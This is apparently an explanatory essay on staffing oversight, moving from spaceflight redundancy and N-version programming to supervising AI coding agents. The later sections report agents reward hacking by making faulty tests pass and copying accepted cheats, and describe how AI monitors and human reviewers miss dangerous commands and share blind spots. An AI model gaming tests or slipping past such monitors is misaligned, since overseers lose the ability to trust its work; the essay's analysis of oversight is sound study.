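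The delay is worse for diagnosis, which usually takes several exchanges. When controllers in Houston first cleared Apollo 14's abort bit, they gave an instruction, waited for the result and then gave the next one, four times in just over two minutes. When Mars is farthest from Earth, four exchanges would take almost three hours. Controllers would have to send the whole sequence at once, with instructions for every result they could foresee.

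Teams on Earth would still be useful for slower problems, such as a course correction planned for the next day, which leaves time for a thorough check by people who did not calculate it. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, proposes that onboard systems automate whatever they safely can, the crew work with them on urgent problems, and the ground manage everything else. He also notes that today's response procedures are "one failure deep", meaning that a procedure may no longer apply if something else breaks while the crew is following it.

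### How often crews have needed urgent help

Wu, Vera and other NASA researchers reviewed the records of earlier flights to find out how much a Mars crew would have to handle. Wu and colleagues found 362 anomalies on the 11 crewed Apollo missions. An engineering expert judged 35 of them, about three per mission, to be significant incidents needing urgent diagnosis. Buckland and colleagues report that the crew relied heavily on mission control's expertise in real time on ten of the 11 missions.

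The researchers counted 33 such incidents on the space station between 2002 and 2019. Buckland and colleagues put the long-run average at 1.7 a year, and the rate in the early years at three to four. Alarms are far more frequent. Vera reports an average of 29 a year in the class that requires the crew or the ground to act immediately to prevent injury, death or damage.

A Mars mission would last about three years, so at 1.7 incidents a year the crew should expect about five that need urgent diagnosis. If incidents occur at random, the chance of having none is less than 1%. A Mars ship would be new, so the higher early rate may be the better guide, and at that rate the crew should expect nine to 12 incidents. These figures are rough, because the station is larger than a Mars ship would be, experts could disagree about which incidents were significant, and urgent doesn't always mean within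 five minutes. But even at a quarter of the average rate, the crew would have about a 72% chance of at least one such incident.

NASA rates the risk as high for Mars missions and for lunar missions of more than 30 days. Four astronauts would have to do urgent work that now draws on more than 80 specialists, and they couldn't count on one of them having seen a particular problem before. After lightning struck Apollo 12 during launch, the telemetry seemed to make no sense, but one controller happened to have seen the same pattern in a test and knew which switch to move.

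Training doesn't close the gap. Wu notes that astronauts now train about ten months for each month in space. At that ratio, a three-year mission would require 30 years of preparation, but flight experts consider two years the practical maximum. A larger crew is possible in principle, and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun once proposed sending at least 70 people.

Wu and Vera cite the US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship as a warning. The ship relied on automation to operate with a core crew of 40. Investigations found this was too few to run the ship safely without overworking people, and by 2016 the Navy had raised the number to 70. Conventional crew calculations had used average workloads, which hide the demands of rare emergencies. The Navy could add crew after the ship was in service, but a spacecraft can't take on more people on its way to Mars.

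The other option is to give the crew better tools. NASA has asked industry for AI that can detect faults, infer their causes, and write and validate repair procedures on board, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reports in *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*. Such a tool could supply some of the missing expertise, but if it reads the same sensors as the ship's automation, a faulty sensor can cause errors in both.

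### What the crew must be able to see and control

A spacecraft must meet NASA's human-rating requirements before it carries people for the agency. NASA set out the technical rules in standard NASA-STD-8719.29 in December 2023. The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft's systems wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. They must also be able to control its flight path and attitude manually, except during parts of the ascent through the atmosphere where manual control would bring no benefit.

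NASA also requires that the crew be able to override higher-level automation, including automatic aborts, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. This exception makes sense because a person who takes over halfway through a fast manoeuvre may be more dangerous than the software. It also means designers have to decide beforehand when the crew can't intervene.

These rules give the crew the authority to stop the automation, but they can use it only if they know something is wrong. The pilots of the 737 MAX had cutout switches but still had to work out that they needed them. On a Mars ship, the monitoring requirement is harder to meet than the authority requirement, because all the telemetry that now goes to Houston would overwhelm a crew of four. Somebody therefore has to choose what the crew sees, and an unforeseen fault may appear in the data left out.

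NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024) covers missions far from Earth. NASA has also begun to practise transferring duties to crews. *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, by Frank, Iverson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which station crews took over managing a water analyser and a set of support computers, both modest systems compared with a cooling loop.

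### Four computers with the same program, and a fifth

Software can also check other software, with no radio delay. The Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, had five flight computers. During critical phases, four of them ran identical programs and compared results. If one disagreed with the other three, the crew and the system could identify it as faulty. United Space Alliance (2007), which operated the Shuttle, explains that the remaining three could then identify a second faulty computer by a two-to-one vote.

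Comparing the four computers' answers works when the computers fail separately. But if the program they share contains a mistake, all four produce the same wrong answer at the same moment. NASA at first planned no backup. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* attributes the later decision to add one to the possibility of such a shared error and to concern about the complexity of keeping four computers in step.

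The fifth computer therefore ran different software, written by a different company, as Johnson describes in *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study*. This software could do much less than the main software, but it could still get the Shuttle into orbit or back to Earth.

| Fault | Four identical programs | Separately written fifth program |
|---|---|---|
| One computer breaks down | Outvoted by the other three | Not needed |
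| A second computer breaks down | Outvoted two to one | Not needed |
| The main program contains a mistake | All four agree on the wrong answer | Can take over, unless it contains a similar mistake |
| Both companies received the same wrong requirement | No protection | No protection |

The separate backup software took control only when an astronaut pressed a button. The crew therefore had to judge for themselves that the four computers were wrong, even though all four agreed.

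The backup also caused a failure. About 20 minutes before the first scheduled launch, on 10 April 1981, technicians and astronauts tried and failed to start it alongside the other four computers. Jack Garman of NASA later explained that a fault in how the systems started up had prevented it. The failure delayed the launch by two days. It illustrates Sagan's point that an added safeguard can disable the thing it protects, although this failure happened safely on the ground.

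When the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reviewed the record, no Shuttle crew had used the backup in flight. This suggests that the main software was reliable, but it leaves the value of the backup untested. The main software did contain errors for the backup to guard against, and *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) analysed ones that had put crews' lives at risk.

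NASA uses both kinds of protection on Orion, its current capsule for lunar missions. Four flight-control modules each contain two processors that check each other. Kugler explains, in an article quoted in *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), that if the two disagree, the module sends nothing, so a wrong answer never reaches the thrusters. The module can restart and rejoin the others within 22 seconds. NASA also added a different type of computer with different software in case all four modules have the same error.

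### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The case for separately written software assumes that different programmers make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment that they first reported in 1985 and described in full in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson).

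Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, which is about 100 standard errors. In two of the cases, eight versions failed at once.

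Their counts also show how much majority voting would have helped. The table averages over every possible set of three versions and counts a failure whenever at least two are wrong.

| Arrangement | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One version | About 700 |
| Three versions voting, actual | About 37 |
| Three versions voting, if independent | About 1 |

Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of 19, but it would have cut them by a factor of more than 600 if the failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would have expected one failure for every 37 that occurred.

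For an average pair of versions, only about 2% of one version's failures coincided with a failure of the other. In the beta-factor model, that is a b of 0.02, far below the values that matter for two people who each miss one fault in ten. But when each version fails in only 0.07% of cases, two versions so rarely fail together by chance that the 2% accounts for nearly all the joint failures. Adding a second very reliable checker therefore brings the full benefit only if the two are almost perfectly independent.

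*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to particular mistakes. Some programmers had made the same logical error. Others had made different errors that caused failures on the same inputs because certain cases were difficult to get right, and keeping the teams apart can't remove that kind of overlap.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter development method would have produced more varied programs. These objections give reason to doubt how far the figure of ten applies elsewhere, and more thorough testing might well have removed some of the shared faults. They are a weaker defence of independence, because much of the earlier evidence for the method also came from students' programs.

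Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed both the experiment and its conclusions. The experiment tested whether separately written versions of a program failed independently, and Knight and Leveson had not claimed that using several versions was worthless. Voting among the versions did improve reliability, which supports their point that several versions can help even if they don't fail independently. One experiment with one small program can't show how many shared failures to expect in a spacecraft's software, but it does show that separate authorship alone doesn't justify multiplying failure rates together.

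A manufacturer also cannot easily prove independence for its own product. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical experiment can establish it at the reliability that life-critical systems need. A common target for such systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. At that rate, even 1,000 computers would have to run for more than a century before one failure would be expected.

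Cost used to limit N-version programming, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made versions cheap enough that people are experimenting with many at once (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). However, different models can make the same mistakes, as the students did.

### Independent verification and validation

Instead of writing a second program, an organisation can pay a second group to examine the first. Verification asks whether the software meets its specification, and validation asks whether it meets the real need, which also covers mistakes in the specification. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) requires three kinds of independence from the developer:

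- Technical: the reviewers did not build the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and choose their own methods and tools.
- Managerial: a separate organisation decides what to examine and when, and can report problems without the developer's permission.
- Financial: the developer doesn't control the reviewers' budget, so it can't end an awkward investigation by cutting the money.

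Technical independence mainly protects the reviewers' reasoning, while managerial and financial independence protect the reviewers from the developer's incentives. None of the three ensures that the reviewers have different information from the developer. A fully independent group can still work from the developer's simulator and miss whatever the simulator leaves out.

NASA set up its IV&V programme in 1993, following recommendations made after the *Challenger* accident. Reviewers examine the requirements, design, code and tests of the software that matters most to safety or mission success. They ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it should not, and whether it will respond properly in abnormal conditions. The last two questions are valuable because developers' tests tend to concentrate on the first.

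### Two errors that passed every check

On 20 December 2019 Boeing launched Starliner on its first test flight to the space station, with nobody on board. SpaceNews reported that the capsule had set its mission clock at the wrong point in the countdown, so the clock was 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, the capsule failed to fire its engines at the right time and used so much propellant that it could not reach the station. An intermittent radio link made it harder for controllers to step in.

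Engineers then rechecked other parts of the software and found a second error while Starliner was still in orbit. The instructions for the service module's thrusters could have made that module hit the crew capsule after the two separated for landing. The team corrected the error in time, and the capsule landed safely two days after launch. Mission control had again found a fault that nobody on board could have been expected to notice, but only because an earlier, more obvious failure had prompted the recheck.

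Via Satellite (2020) reported that both errors had passed through multiple safeguards before the flight. Boeing had even tested Starliner's electronics together with the rocket's at the rocket maker's site, according to Aerospace America, but it ended the test at the point where the spacecraft separates from the rocket. The clock error took effect just after that point, so a second team could have repeated the test correctly and still missed it. Running the test a few minutes longer would have been a better check than adding reviewers.

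A joint review by NASA and Boeing found 49 gaps in the software testing, according to GeekWire, and called for 61 corrective actions, including stronger peer review. It later added 19 recommendations about the communications problem. NASA's head of human exploration, Douglas Loverro, told reporters that "our NASA oversight was insufficient" (Insurance Journal, *NASA Says Software Errors May Have Doomed Boeing Starliner Flight Test*, 2020).

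The thruster failures on Starliner's crewed flight in 2024 were a different problem, which the corrections did not prevent. NASA's investigators blamed hardware failures, leadership mistakes, a poor working culture and gaps in qualification (the testing meant to show that equipment will work in flight conditions). Five thrusters failed during a single approach, so counting each spare thruster as a separate safeguard would have made the spacecraft look much safer than it was.

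## Staffing the review of AI agents

In human spaceflight, many specialists on the ground watch over a few people in orbit. Companies that use AI agents want the opposite ratio, with one person responsible for several agents or even dozens. These agents are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, change files or send messages. Most of the published evidence on supervising agents concerns two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them.

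### Four ways to supervise an agent

| What the person does | What the person sees | Can the person still stop the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | One command or file change, just before it happens | Yes, the agent waits |
| Reviews finished work | The result, such as a set of code changes | Only its release; anything the agent did along the way has happened |
| Samples logs | The full record of a few tasks | No |
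| Answers alerts from an AI monitor | The actions that the monitor flagged | Yes, if the monitor checks before the action; otherwise no |

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Asking first gives the user the best chance to stop an action, but each prompt shows only one step, and each step of a bad plan can look harmless. Per-action control was still common in spring 2026. In a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals for Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

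An agent can run for hours when people review only its finished work. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, leaves research agents working overnight, and its engineers review the proposed code in the morning. They can reject the code, but that would not restore a database an agent had deleted overnight. The amount of work behind each review is also growing. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026 about a quarter of individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. The task times are approximate because a language model estimated them.

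### How many agents people run

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed Codex usage for OpenAI in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. According to Antoine Buteau's *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, a summary of the study, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two sessions at once. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran five or more agents at once during the week.

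The median OpenAI user ran Codex for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. The 99th-percentile user ran it for about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. A person at that level who works an eight-hour day would have to cover almost nine hours of agent work every hour.

These figures count the agents people start and don't measure how many they can supervise effectively. OpenAI's staff also know the technology unusually well and have no usage limits, so their habits are a poor basis for setting another company's crewing level.

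### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer with no other objections would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Other behaviour suggests that people want fewer decisions. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also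 interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns against 5% for new users, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which is closer to how a pilot uses an autopilot.

To test how reliably people reject dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

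The testers had none of their own code at stake, so a programmer protecting a real project might do better. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its users could do without prompts. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

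People give other requests more thought. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

### A worked example with 200 agents

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each of which takes 30 consequential actions a day, such as changing a live system or sending data to a customer. A person needs two minutes to review one:

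200 agents × 30 actions × 2 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours a day

If each reviewer can do this for six hours a day, the company needs about 33 reviewers, or one for every six agents. This estimate leaves out holidays and night shifts and assumes that requests arrive evenly. If they don't, agents will queue for approval, as the robotaxis did for help.

At two minutes per decision, each reviewer would make 180 decisions a day and reach the 50th after an hour and 40 minutes. Most people spend less time than that on a permission prompt, so reviewers might not tire as Anthropic's testers did. But the company would be unwise to assume that the quality of reviews stays the same throughout the day.

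If one action in 1,000 is harmful, there are six harmful actions a day. Reviewing a random 5% of the logs takes ten hours a day, less than two people's work. On average, the sample contains 0.3 of the six harmful actions, and on 74% of days it contains none. Reviewers who never made a mistake would find one harmful action every three or four days, after it had happened, and about 19 others would go unreviewed in that time.

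Sampling works better for faults that recur. If a badly written instruction makes the agents repeat the same harmful action 40 times, a 5% sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. Sampling can also estimate how common harm is. Over 20 days, the company would review 6,000 actions and expect to find six harmful ones. Finding six would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.4 to 2.2 per 1,000 actions, so the sample would reveal a tenfold increase but could easily miss a doubling.

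### The case for an AI monitor

An AI monitor can check all 6,000 actions before they happen. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode" unless the user chose otherwise. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually tries a safer route or asks the user.

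Anthropic ran the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well early and late in a session. Anthropic also reports how far the two checks overlapped, which makes it possible to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
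| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they rejected only six. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, like the difficult inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The testers therefore added very little. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

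How the company combines the two checks matters far more. If the classifier only raises an alert and a person has to confirm it, both must object before a command is stopped. In this experiment, that would have stopped 137 commands, or 13%. People might look more closely at a command that a monitor has flagged, but they would have to look much more closely to make up the difference. Blocking should therefore be the default, and a person should have to act to overrule it.

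Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve individual commands after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to review commands just when the agent has repeatedly attempted something risky, possibly late in a long session. A company with a review team could pause the agent at that point and call a rested reviewer.

The 89% was measured on commands that the experimenters chose to be clearly dangerous, so it doesn't show how often the classifier misses subtler mistakes that the agent makes by itself. Another limit is that Anthropic built both the classifier and the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is ambiguous or when the classifier lacks information about the environment.

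When the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, the classifier at first missed 12% of them. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. A monitor that can look up where data are going doesn't have to rely solely on the agent's account.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

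### How a monitor changes the number of reviewers

In the example with 200 agents, suppose the monitor blocks 89% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It then blocks about 65 actions a day, and five of those blocks are justified.

| Arrangement | Human reviews a day | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions found, out of 6 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything and never err | 6,000 | 33 | 6 |
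| People review everything as well as Anthropic's testers did | 6,000 | 33 | 0.8 |
| People review a 5% sample and never err | 300 | 1.7 | 0.3, afterwards |
| The monitor checks everything and people review its blocks | 65 | 0.4 | 5.3, if people uphold every justified block |

The number of reviewers needed depends largely on the false-alarm rate. If the monitor wrongly blocked 10% of harmless actions, the company would need 3.4 reviewers instead of 0.4, and the reviewers would soon learn that over 99% of blocks are false alarms.

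Even the better monitor lets through about two harmful actions every three days. Reviewing a 5% sample of the actions it allowed would take ten hours a day and find a miss about once a month. This is a poor way to catch harm, but without some such check the company would not know how much the monitor misses.

The hours saved could be spent on the most dangerous actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If 60 of the 6,000 actions are such changes, two people could each spend ten minutes on every one, without seeing the other's answer, for a combined 20 hours of work a day. That would take between three and four reviewers, about a tenth of the number needed to review every action.

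### Whether models make the same mistakes

A monitor from a different developer sounds like an independent check. Two papers from 2025 measured how far different language models err alike.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

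| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and again found that the models' errors were correlated.

A monitor that checks an agent's work by finding its own answer and comparing the two will approve an error if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model to grade others without an answer key. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer.

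Choosing a monitor from a different developer than the agent's helps only a little. After allowing for accuracy, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs from different companies, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace. Most of the excess agreement was also present between models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so replacing a weak monitor with a strong one could reduce misses but make a larger share of the remaining ones coincide with the agent's errors.

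Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. They started from an existing measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

This similarity measure counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the similarity is (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%, which is close to what the beta-factor model gives when half of all misses have a common cause.

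Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% right, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

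A comparison of 130 models of different abilities found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when different developers had built them. If that trend has continued, today's much stronger models share more of their remaining blind spots than those models did.

Both papers rely mainly on exam-style questions, and reviewing an action may be easier than answering a question. Recognising that a command will delete a database doesn't require knowing how to complete the agent's task. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight has shown promise where checking a solution is easier than producing it. These results are therefore a reason to measure the overlap between a particular agent and monitor, but they don't provide a value of b for a company to use in its own calculation.

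### Agents that see each other's work

Some companies have agents work in teams and build on each other's results, so agreement among the agents may not be independent confirmation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested what happens when one agent cheats.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In team conditions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

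| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Majority voting, which Knight and Leveson found helpful for separately written programs, would be almost useless here. Suppose three agents attempt a task and the company accepts whatever at least two of them do. If each cheats independently 7% of the time, the company accepts a cheat about 1.4% of the time. But if the first agent's cheat is recorded as accepted and each of the others follows it 94% of the time, the company accepts a cheat nearly every time the first agent cheats, or about 7% of the time, so the two extra agents provide almost no protection.

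The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. A reviewer therefore doesn't always share the failures of agents that use the same model, at least when the violation is visible in the code and the reviewer only has to judge it. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Rejecting a cheat protected the company from that work but did much less to keep other agents from following its example. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

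Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater in the record and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 of 80 did, and after two warnings, only two did. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. A check should therefore come before the system marks work as accepted and shows it to other agents.

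The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, while the OpenAI models and two small open models were all more likely to cheat after seeing one. This is stronger evidence for mixing models from different developers than the exam questions provide. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

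All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The cheating did not always last. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but every agent followed the rules on the second. Because the agents were doing the work rather than reviewing it, the experiments are better evidence about comparing peers' answers than about dedicated monitors.

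According to tbreak, Google DeepMind saw a similar pattern in a group of agents that shared a library of results. Some agents noticed the cheating, checked it and complained, but they had no way to stop it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under it, while one that only writes software usually would not.

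The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
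- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The article sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

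This rule does well on one test of independence, because either person can prevent the action by refusing to confirm the match. The word "separately" should also stop the second person from merely countersigning the first one's decision. But both may look at the same blurred image beside the same suggested face. Under the Act's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator, so they can share incentives as well as information.

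The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote identification, so national legislators will largely decide how often two people have to check a match.

None of this is binding yet. Under the 2026 amendments published on EUR-Lex, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

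Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The arrangement in Anthropic's experiment might well have passed a checklist, since the testers could read every command and had a button to reject it, but the experiment showed that they missed six out of seven.

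## Testing a proposed crewing level and monitoring it in service

A proposed crew for a waterworks, a reactor or an airliner needs a test like Anthropic's, in which examiners plant errors and count how many the crew catches. Crewing also needs monitoring afterwards, because the crew on duty a few years later may be smaller, busier or less well trained than the one that passed.

### Setting up the test

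Suppose the waterworks that needed two people to cope with a frozen chlorine sensor has installed a second sensor and displays its reading at the desk. The owner now wants to run the night shift with one person.

The owner should first choose a baseline, normally the present crew at the present plant, facing the same events. Without one, nobody can tell whether a fault was missed because the crew was smaller or because the display would lead any crew to miss it. In the NASA and FAA simulator trial, two-pilot crews also failed to manage the cabin pressure, which showed that a second pilot would not have helped. Each operator should work in both the baseline and the proposed crew, in random order, so that a few unusually good operators don't skew the result.

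Next, the owner should write down the pass limits before the first run, since almost any result looks acceptable to someone who has already paid for the change. Most limits follow from the deadlines in the task list. The owner should also specify in advance which tasks a busy crew may drop.

| Planted event | What could alert the operator | Time measured | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control software fails | An alarm | From the alarm to the first adjustment at the desk | 1 min |
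| One sensor freezes at a normal reading | The difference between the two sensors | From the freeze to the operator's first check | 20 min |
| Dirt in a shared pipe makes both sensors read too high | The hourly hand test | From the start of the fault to a corrected dose | 70 min |
| The operator collapses | Nobody is left to alert | From the collapse to somebody taking over | 10 min |

The automation raises an alarm for only the first of these events. A test consisting only of alarms would measure how well people respond when the automation works, but not omission errors. The dirty pipe matters most because it defeats the new sensor that is supposed to justify the smaller crew.

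The collapse scenario tests different things depending on crew size. With two operators, the examiner removes one and watches how the other copes, or asks one to act confused and times how long the other takes to notice. With one operator, the scenario tests whether the distribution centre realises that nobody at the plant is answering.

The test should also include long quiet periods, because operators who get a new fault every ten minutes soon expect the next one and stay more alert than they would on a real night shift.

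Detection time should be measured from when the fault begins, even if no alarm sounds, and the results must include faults that nobody finds. Suppose one crew finds all ten planted faults in an average of six minutes, while another finds only the five easy ones, in two minutes each. Averaging only the faults found would make the worse crew look three times as fast.

Workload ratings are worth collecting, but they can't replace these measurements. A low rating may mean that the operator had plenty of capacity left or never noticed the fault. Pilots in the European trials rated their workload when alone as comfortable, but several believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

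### What a small trial can prove

If a crew fails a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of getting through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With six runs, p is 39%. A crew that bad would still have a perfect record one time in 20.

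| Runs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. At four runs a day, 300 runs take 75 days, while three million would take more than 2,000 years.

Rejecting a crew takes far fewer runs than approving one. Suppose the owner will accept a failure rate of 1%. A crew that just met this standard would fail two or more of six runs only about once in 700 such trials, so two failures in six are good grounds for turning the proposal down. Six successes don't show that a crew is good, because a mediocre crew would often achieve them too. Simulator tests can therefore reveal a bad crewing level in an afternoon, but they can't establish that a disaster will be rare.

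These figures are optimistic if the same people do several runs each. If two crews do three runs each and the main uncertainty is whether a crew understands the plant, the trial provides closer to two independent observations than six. Two successes in two observations are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%.

Comparing crew sizes takes more data than most trials collect. If the present and proposed crews both find 90% of planted faults, the owner must plant about 450 faults per crew to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points. A trial with about 30 faults per crew would usually detect a fall from 90% to 60%.

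Starting each run with a fault solves part of the problem. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and the crew mishandles it 1% of the time, the mishandled faults lead to an accident about once in a million hours. The crew's part of that estimate can be supported by 300 runs in which the crew handles the fault correctly, but the rest depends on knowing how often the fault occurs. The estimate also covers only faults that somebody thought to simulate, and Boeing's engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that set off MCAS.

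### How NuScale got approval for three operators

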